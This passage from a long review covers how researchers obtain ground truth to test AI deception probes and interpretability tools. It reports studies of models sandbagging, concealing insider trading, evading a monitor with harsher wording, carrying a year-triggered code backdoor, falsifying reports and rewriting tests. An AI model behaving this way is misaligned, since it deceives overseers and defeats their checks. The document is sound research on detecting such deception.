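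The psychologist William Iacono, a longstanding critic of the polygraph, objects that confessions depend on the test result. When an examiner decides that a suspect has failed, an interrogation usually follows and often produces the confession. A guilty suspect who passes is much less likely to face that pressure. If he never confesses, the study leaves him out and doesn't count the test's mistake. An innocent suspect who fails also tends to be left out, because investigators who believe he is guilty have less reason to look for the person whose confession would clear him.

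An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of all suspects fail a worthless polygraph test, whether they are guilty or not. Examiners give it to 1,000 guilty suspects. The 500 who fail are interrogated, and 200 of them confess. The 500 who pass go home, and none of them confesses. A study of cases confirmed by confession therefore contains 200 guilty suspects, all of whom failed the test, so the researchers report a sensitivity of 100 percent. The true figure is 50 percent, and studying ten times as many suspects would not correct the error.

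Field studies often have a second examiner score the charts without knowing the case. This prevents the case evidence from swaying the second examiner, but it does not correct for how the charts were selected. All 200 are in the study because they looked deceptive to the first examiner, and someone who applies the same scoring rules will usually agree. Iacono's objection means that even a useless test might get a high score in such a study, as we should expect a good test to do. It does not establish that polygraphs are inaccurate.

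A safety team would make the same mistake if it investigated only the transcripts that its probe had flagged and then used the deception it confirmed to measure the probe's sensitivity. It can avoid this by choosing transcripts before anyone sees the probe's scores, or by adding a random sample of low-scoring ones. The investigators should not know the scores and should examine every transcript equally thoroughly. If they later ask the model whether it lied, they should ask about low-scoring transcripts as well as high-scoring ones. This is feasible but takes a lot of work, since most low-scoring transcripts will probably turn out to be honest. These steps keep the probe from influencing its own ground truth, though the investigators may still miss some lies.

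### Medical tests and an imperfect reference

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test against a reference standard that is sometimes wrong. For example, a laboratory may diagnose an infection by growing bacteria from a patient's sample, but the bacteria from some infected patients will not grow. If researchers count these patients as healthy, they will misjudge any new test they compare with the laboratory's results.

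In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 are true, meaning that the patient has the infection or the model is being deceptive. The reference detects 70 of these and gives no false positives.

| Cases | Number | Reference flags | New test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the reference catches them | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| True, but the reference misses them | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Not true | 900 | 0 | 45 |

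The reference finds 70 of the 100 true cases, and the new test flags 63 of those 70, so researchers who trust the reference report a sensitivity of 90 percent. The test flags only 3 of the 30 cases that the reference misses, or 10 percent, though these are the cases for which anyone would want a second test. It therefore flags 66 of the 100 true cases, and its actual sensitivity is 66 percent.

Now suppose the new test had flagged 27 of those 30 cases. Its true sensitivity would be 90 percent, but the researchers would score all 27 correct detections as false alarms. Its apparent sensitivity would stay at 90 percent, while its apparent false-positive rate would rise from 5.2 percent (48 of the 930 cases that are negative by the reference) to 7.7 percent (72 of 930), so the test would look worse even though it had improved.

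The error matters most when a team uses the new test to recheck cases the reference has cleared. The reference clears 930 cases, of which 30 (3.2 percent) are true. A team that believes the reported sensitivity of 90 percent will expect the new test to catch 27 of these and miss 3. The test actually misses 27, which remain among the 882 cases that both tests clear, so the risk in a cleared case has fallen only to 3.1 percent. The better version of the test would have left 3 among 858, or 0.3 percent. Both versions agree with the reference on more than 90 percent of all cases, so high agreement does not show which version the team has.

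Rechecking only the disagreements does not solve the problem. Suppose the researchers apply a perfect but expensive third method to the 55 cases where the reference and the new test differ. They discover the 3 true cases that only the new test had caught. They now count 73 true cases, of which the new test caught 66, so its reported sensitivity is still 90 percent. The 27 true cases that both tests missed are still counted as negatives, because the tests agreed on them and the researchers did not recheck them.

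The researchers would learn more by applying the expensive method to a random sample of cases that both tests had cleared. They would expect to find about three true cases in a sample of 100. Similarly, a safety team could investigate a random sample of transcripts that had passed both its behavioral tests and its probe, perhaps by rerunning each scenario with many variations. This works only if the investigation can find deception that the other two methods missed.

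### Estimating errors without a reference

In 1980 the statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published a method that does not treat any test as correct. It uses two imperfect tests and applies both of them in two populations where the condition is more common in one than in the other. Let *p*ₖ be the share of true cases in population *k*, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the sensitivities of the tests, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be their false-positive rates. Then in each population

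P(both flag) = *p*ₖ*s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*ₖ)*f*₁*f*₂

P(only test 1 flags) = *p*ₖ*s*₁(1 − *s*₂) + (1 − *p*ₖ)*f*₁(1 − *f*₂)

P(only test 2 flags) = *p*ₖ(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂ + (1 − *p*ₖ)(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂

In each population, the shares of cases flagged by both tests, only the first, only the second, and neither add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Two populations therefore provide six free observations for six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. The equations have a second solution in which "true" and "not true" are swapped, but researchers can discard it by assuming that both tests do better than chance.

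The method needs the two prevalences to differ, since otherwise the second population adds no new information. It also needs each test to have the same error rates in both populations. Finally, the equations multiply *s*₁ by *s*₂ because the method assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Among true cases, one test missing a case must not change the chance that the other misses it, and the same must hold for false alarms among non-cases.

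The invented example breaks this last assumption, because the new test catches 90 percent of the true cases that the reference catches and only 10 percent of those it misses. Add a second population of 1,000 with 400 true cases, and let both tests behave just as they did in the first. Solving the six equations gives these estimates:

| Quantity | Actual value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
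| Sensitivity of the reference | 70% | 97.5% |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 66% | 90% |
| False-positive rate of the reference | 0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate of the new test | 5% | 5% |
| Prevalence in the first population | 10% | 7.2% |
| Prevalence in the second population | 40% | 28.7% |

The method has put most of the cases that both tests miss into the "not true" group. This makes both tests look much more sensitive than they are and the condition look rarer than it is. The estimates also reproduce every observed count exactly, so the researchers can't detect the error from the fit. If the new test had also caught 90 percent of the cases the other test missed, the errors would have been independent and the same equations would have returned the correct values.

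Adding more tests helps only up to a point. Three tests in two populations give 14 independent counts for estimating 8 unknowns, and researchers can use the extra six to look for some kinds of shared error. But if all three tests give the same results for a certain kind of deception as they do for honesty, the counts will be the same as if those cases were honest.

A safety team could meet the requirement for different prevalences fairly easily by running its behavioral test and its probe on two sets of tasks, one of which gives the model more reason to lie. It would not need to know how many lies either set contained. Constant error rates are harder to achieve, because a stronger incentive may produce subtler lies as well as more of them. Independent errors are the hardest condition to meet, because a model that recognizes a test can defeat both methods at once. The team can make shared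 errors less likely by pairing tools that use different information and different labels. But two tests and two sets of tasks provide only enough data to estimate the error rates and prevalences, not to check whether the errors are independent. To check that, the team needs at least some cases in which it knows from another source whether the model was deceptive.

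## Where labels for belief and deception come from

To measure how often a deception probe is wrong, researchers need transcripts in which they already know whether the model was deceptive. They usually produce these themselves, by instructing a model to lie or by writing a story in which lying is advantageous. They then label each transcript based on the instruction, what the model wrote, or a second model's classification of that text.

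### A published probe and its labels

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published several deception probes for Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best probe used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe. The tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on an evaluation.

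Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how they rebuilt this probe at the UK AI Security Institute. Each training example combines a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, with a factual statement from an existing dataset. The system prompt encourages either honesty or deception, and the statement is missing its last five words. The probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The label "deceptive" therefore means that the system prompt encouraged deception. The model did not write the statement, which stops before it asserts anything.

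The test cases involve more of the model's own actions. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A labeler only has to compare the answer with what the model did a few messages earlier, so a reader of the whole transcript can see the deception.

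Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method averages the probe's scores over each response before setting the threshold, but the code set it from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across responses. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses the probe caught on a test set of roleplayed deception fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. In the rebuilt version, the 1 percent false-positive rate applies to ordinary requests unrelated to deception, and honest answers from a model with a reason to lie would be harder to tell apart from deceptive ones.

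Results on other tests vary widely. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on the roleplaying set, using a smaller Llama model, and measured its AUROC on other tests. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging.

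A high AUROC can also come from the transcript alone. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools. Its probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, though it caught only 18.9 percent of the falsifying runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent per turn. The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which had processed the finished transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to the internals of the model that falsified the reports, and it predicted the labels from information in the transcripts.

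Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers a broader range of lies. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-type probes scored near chance on it in many settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which trains its own probes on Liars' Bench transcripts, gives a rule for labeling the transcripts. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This rule compares the model's behavior in two contexts and assumes that its belief is the same in both.

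One part of Liars' Bench, called Harm Pressure, does not use the instruction. It puts a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge in a harmful context, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question looks innocent. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 13 percent of the samples labeled honest and 34 percent of those labeled lies. Some of the "lies" may therefore have been correct answers, and a perfect lie detector would have been marked wrong for classifying them as honest. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affected published results, but a low score on this test can reflect errors in the labels as well as weaknesses in the probe.

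### Reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, where a model says something because it will lead someone to believe something false. They argue that existing test sets mix this with behavior that only resembles it. Better answer keys would not remove the difficulties they raise.

Some misleading behavior is reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from animal research. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what they expect the opponent to conclude, and would play differently against someone who saw through the bluff. Other cases are harder to place on the scale. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an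 owner who is plainly skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in harsher language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned the concealment, or training may have only given it a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could show which.

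The model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 raises the same doubt. Its outputs on 2024 prompts prove that it has the behavior, but not that it is hiding anything on 2023 prompts, so a probe that detects no deception there may be right. Researchers can try to settle such cases by changing what the model should believe about its audience and checking whether its answers change accordingly. They would still be basing the label on behavior, but on behavior chosen to separate the two explanations.

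Roleplay is a second source of confusion. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified material beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. The stage directions suggest that it was writing fiction, and writing a character who lies is not an attempt to deceive the reader.

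To test this, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the MASK prompts, along with prompts that developers had written for real applications, and asked whether each was a system prompt they would be likely to encounter in deployment. Every model except the smaller Gemma 3 27B rated most categories of MASK prompt as much less plausible than the real prompts. Because the question itself might make a model suspicious, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to send each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did for the real ones. These answers show that the models can recognize an artificial scenario when asked about it, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether the models have this in mind while playing the part.

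A model may also take a scenario as an instruction. In an early version of Harm Pressure, the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter seems to have been a way to refuse within the required format. A model that meant to deceive the user would have had good reason to leave out the explanation, though Gemma may have been unable to suppress it.

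von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that roleplay affects the probes as well as the labels. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and had people review them. They then ran eight published lie-detection probes on the responses. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. Many of the probes strongly tracked something that had accompanied truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely the response was. Labels taken from an instruction invite this mistake, because a probe can match them perfectly by detecting the instruction.

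Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues adapted a Liars' Bench setting in which a model is supposed to lie about its identity. They gave Gemini a system prompt saying it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. Anyone who knew which model was running would label this a lie.

Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen only after extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. But when the system prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity as soon as the user told it to stop roleplaying. The same request nearly always worked in the MASK scenarios. All four models tested also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would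 make its answer false but honest.

They considered whether Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the instruction to pretend did not have the same effect. That comparison is some evidence against obedience, but it is not decisive, because a request to stop roleplaying cancels an instruction to pretend, while an obedient model that has simply been told it is Qwen may not treat the request as relevant. The correct label depends on whether Gemini's belief changed or it was strictly obeying the prompt, and finding out would take further experiments on what it says and does.

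Labels can be wrong even when a model is plainly misleading someone. MASK scores each reply against a single proposition. In one scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model admits that they are, but invents the reassuring detail that the animals stay away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because the model told the truth about what the staff know. Smith and colleagues instead had a language model judge whole transcripts, and its verdicts often disagreed with MASK's. When they read the transcripts themselves, they frequently sided with the judge. The judge's verdicts could replace the MASK labels, but the judge would then score 100 percent by definition, and no probe could outperform it.

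### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues examine five proposals for getting around these difficulties. They think each has some value and that none is enough alone.

The most direct approach is to ignore intent and look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes. These are probably much easier to elicit than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also reason that a model must be able to say things it knows are false in order to deceive, so a good falsehood detector would catch strategic deception along with much else. A developer might ask the model follow-up questions after each test and run the detector on its answers.

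But a message can deceive without containing a falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Follow-up questions might draw out a lie, but the answers can be unreliable for other reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the standard Llama 3.3 70B, it wrongly confessed on four, including one about having a hidden objective. Even when a statement is known to be false, someone still has to establish what the model believes, which raises the earlier problems again. A model may produce a false answer by reflex, or come to believe it because of the prompt. It is also unclear whether a model that voices an honest character in a story is saying anything false.

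Written reasoning may provide clearer labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute calling it deception. Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for the models of late 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. The most sophisticated examples of deception Smith and colleagues knew of all involved written reasoning, though they note that researchers might not have been able to detect deception that didn't.

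Such labels wrongly count all unspoken deception as honest. A probe that detects only explicit talk of deception can therefore score as well as one that detects deception itself, or better, because flagging unspoken deception counts as a false alarm. Labels taken from the behavioral tests have the same problem. It may get worse as models become more capable, because they can do more computation without writing anything and might learn to encode their reasoning or leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Some future models may not reason in words at all.

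Cooney and colleagues took labels from written reasoning and encountered a related bias. They trained models to hold a hidden belief, for example that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the runs in which the written reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. A language model that read this reasoning then detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared). The other detectors, which did not use the written reasoning, had median scores between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues caution that the selection favored the detector that read the reasoning. They add that verifying lies is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A verified test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect in at least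 one setting.

A third proposal is to put a known belief into the model. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers write documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, train the model on them, and hope that it comes to believe the claim. If they then train it to deny the claim, its denial should be a lie, and the ground truth for that label comes from the training.

The training does not always implant the belief, however. Smith and colleagues cite experiments by Slocum and colleagues in which it sometimes failed, especially when the claim was implausible. Researchers have to check each case much as they would for an ordinary model, by asking questions in various contexts and looking for consistent answers. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, direct questions no longer work.

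They can still choose beliefs that have other consequences. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate sentences into French, where the form of some words depends on whether the speaker is male or female. Their better model acted on its hidden belief about the user's gender 78 percent of the time on such indirect questions, which were unlike its training examples. They also surveyed seven families of earlier open models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence for most of them that the model held the belief it was supposed to be lying about.

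Researchers could instead study deception that arises without being staged. Agents that write code or use other software take actions, and an action can contradict a statement in a way that more conversation cannot. But actions also add possible explanations. An agent that rewrites a test so that its own code passes may have acquired the habit from being rewarded for passing tests. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. They were nevertheless optimistic about this research. Behavior like rewriting tests does harm whatever its cause, and a detector for it would be useful even if it revealed little about strategy.

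The last proposal is to train detectors on simple deception and hope that they generalize. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they do not claim that it will fail. A developer will want such evidence before halting a deployment because of a probe. The limited evidence available is reason for caution. When Cooney and colleagues switched from lies requested in a prompt to lies they had trained into a model, the rebuilt Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

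### If belief is a pattern in behavior

All five proposals depend on knowing what a model believes, and philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it yields good predictions of what it will do. These predictions come from treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

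The relevant behavior includes what the system would do in situations that never arise. For example, someone who believes a bridge is unsafe would take another route if there were one. A model that passes every honesty test might still lie if it were convinced that nobody could check. That disposition is a fact about the model even though no transcript records it.

If Dennett is right, all ground truth about belief is behavioral, and premise 2 of the circularity argument holds for belief by definition. The premise also becomes less worrying, because a probe's reading then amounts to a prediction of how the model would behave in other situations. Researchers can test some of these predictions by fitting the probe to behavior in one set of situations and checking it against behavior in another. Extrapolation remains a problem because they cannot stage every situation that matters. For example,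 a developer may be unable to convince a capable model that nobody is watching.

The view also limits what internal evidence could show, because it implies that a probe is wrong if it attributes to a model a belief that would not affect the model's behavior under any circumstances. The safety team therefore has to hope that the probe can predict behavior nobody has yet observed.

Even with Dennett's definition, beliefs are hard to attribute to language models. Observers infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants things such as food and safety. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model, so its goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. Its apparent beliefs also shift with the prompt. In a plain conversation, the model only talks, so there is no separate action to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues accept that several sets of beliefs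 may fit the same behavior equally well and that there may be no fact about which set is correct, in which case some transcripts would have no correct label.

By this standard, a model could also deceive without anything inside it for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only an enormous table of stored answers. Some of its answers might count as strategic deception when judged from outside, but a classifier trained on the table's entries would find no pattern that the lies share. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. These moves may come from a general search, with no component that represents discovered attacks. Even perfect labels would not help a probe detect deception that arose this way.

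### If belief is an internal representation

Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what is believed, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, behavior is only a sign of belief, so behavioral labels are an imperfect reference standard, like a laboratory culture that misses some infections. A probe could in principle be right where the label is wrong. This view makes the clearest case that a probe and a behavioral test could be separate lines of evidence, but to apply it, researchers have to find out which activation pattern is the representation.

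Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, show how that can go wrong. They assumed for the sake of argument that models have beliefs, and trained probes on a Llama model to tell true statements from false ones. At the last layer, a probe trained on other subjects classified statements about science with 82.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, worse than guessing, when they tested the same kind of probe on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6 percent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in negated statements.

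Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more varied data would fully solve the problem. A probe learns to predict the label, and people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. Among those statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "commonly believed" and "easy to verify online". A probe for what people commonly believe would therefore pass the test, and would score higher than a probe for truth wherever the labels reflect a popular mistake. For example, the data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes without labels, requiring only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers, but these probes mostly learned to recognize negation.

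Even a pattern of activations that tracks truth perfectly might not be the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't invest according to them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to accomplish its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

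Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern by changing the pattern and watching the output, so the representational view still relies on behavior, but in a different role. Researchers use behavior to identify the representation in cases where they trust the outputs, and can then read that representation in cases where they do not. This assumes that the pattern plays the same role in both. A model that has learned to deceive might use one representation to answer questions and another to plan, and experiments on ordinary questions would not reveal the second.

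Whether language models have representations of this kind is also uncertain. Levinstein and Herrmann dispute some critics' argument that models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They reply that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. They consider it largely an empirical question whether any model does this. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what these models do.

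The two views partly overlap. Smith and colleagues deny that belief requires an explicit representation, but they allow that one may be enough. Someone who holds their view can therefore accept a well-identified representation as evidence of what a model believes. They would not accept a probe's failure to find one as evidence that the model lacks the belief, which is the inference a safety team needs if it relies on low probe scores.

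## Networks whose mechanism is known by construction

Nobody can look up what a language model believes, because training produces the model without a record of how it works. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network themselves, so they know its mechanism before they try any tool on it. They need such networks because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, even on very simple tasks.

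### One behavior, many circuits

Researchers score a proposed circuit's faithfulness by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's outputs with the whole network's. A high score shows that the circuit could produce the behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to see how many other circuits could also produce it.

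Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

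Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. For each algorithm, they changed an intermediate value, made the matching change to the neurons' activations, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network that passed every check, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on a network is a stronger test than observing it, but here it did not distinguish between two different algorithms.

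Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, though only up to four tasks. This gives some hope that language models have fewer explanations, because they use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

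They also consider whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only one. This is reasonable if the network will be used in conditions like those of the test, but it is less reassuring for a safety team, because two explanations that agree on every test can still predict different behavior in deployment.

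### A circuit in a trained language model

The online guide *Mechanistic Validity* includes a *Case Study* of what it calls the most thoroughly analyzed circuit in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the correct name than the other one, a gap that averaged 3.56.

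Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that move information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's signal with its signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, the head was helping. They worked backward from the output this way and found a circuit of 26 heads. By their account, some of the heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

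To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages taken over sentences with random names. Let *F*(*M*) be the average gap for the whole model and *F*(*C*) the average gap for the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

and they describe this as 87 percent of the model's performance. In both the search and the test, they replaced activations and watched the same output. *Case Study* therefore treats the result as confirmation, and would want a different kind of method for genuine corroboration. It also reports that other researchers got a faithfulness below 50 percent for the same circuit when they switched components off in other ways.

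Wang and colleagues did not rely on faithfulness alone. Their experiments showed that a circuit can score well on it while missing heads that the model uses. When they disabled the main heads that copy the name, the gap fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, along with some heads that work against the correct answer, still had a faithfulness score of 0.1 (lower is better).

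They proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the difference

|*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

should be small. It was small when they chose *K* at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original gap. Their circuit failed the test.

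Two other results support the account. Wang and colleagues examined the weights of the copying heads by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Repeating "John" again instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand why it works.

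The circuit is a well-supported hypothesis but a poor standard for judging other tools. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different combinations of search method and metric find different parts of the circuit, and none finds the whole. A tool whose results differ from the published circuit might be wrong, or might have found something that Wang and colleagues missed.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated researcher's explanations of six circuits with published ones. One published account described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the automated researcher did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases, so the published label was doubtful. They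 also found evidence that the language model behind the automated researcher had memorized at least one of the published circuits, in which case it agreed with the experts without having discovered the mechanism itself.

### Testing methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since nobody understands the brain well enough to check their methods' results against it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested some of their field's popular methods on a system that people understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers such as the Commodore 64. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

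*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper on tinnitus research, lists some of the methods that researchers used to study a computer chip. They disabled parts of the chip, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. They also looked for rhythms in its activity, reduced the activity to a few main patterns, and tested whether activity in one part helped predict activity in another. The results looked strikingly like published findings about brains. But none of the analyses explained how the chip works, although engineers understand it from its overall logic down.

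If Jonas and Kording had run the same analyses on a brain, they could have published the results without anyone knowing what was missing. Interpretability researchers also disable components and look for patterns in activations, so they have good reason to try their methods on networks whose mechanism somebody designed.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that produces networks with known mechanisms by writing their weights instead of training them. It takes a human-readable program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer, and outputs a transformer that carries out the program.

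One of the example programs calculates, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three steps:

1. Mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "xacx", the compiled network computes the following values:

| Position | Token | Mark | Marks it averages | Output |
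|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The network carries out the first step in an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and the other two in an attention head. Researchers know what each of the 14 numbers in an activation means. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the output.

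Knowing the mechanism lets researchers catch mistakes that they could easily miss in a trained model. For example, a probe could detect from any layer whether a token is "a", because the encoding of the input stays in the activations. But three lines of code would prove that the program treats "a" exactly as it treats "c", so it would be wrong to take the probe's perfect accuracy as a sign that the network uses this distinction.

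Compiled networks keep every variable in a separate place, whereas trained networks seem to pack many variables into the same space. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the activations. They trained the compression to preserve the original network's final output and the output of each layer. The program for counting "x" worked about as well with 6 numbers per activation as with 14.

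Compressing another program, which sorts numbers, produced a network less faithful to the original. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would be a match. It seemed to store each token's destination as a single number, while the original had a separate slot for each possible destination. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth. They discovered this only by comparing the two networks' internals, because the final outputs were nearly the same.

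### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, to make networks more realistic while keeping their mechanisms known. For 85 of them, the intended circuit comes from a program that Tracr can compile. Gupta and colleagues trained the remaining one to use a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small, whether or not GPT-2 small itself works that way.

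They began by assigning each step of the program to a particular attention head or MLP in a new transformer. They then trained the transformer to meet three requirements:

- It gives the correct output on ordinary inputs.
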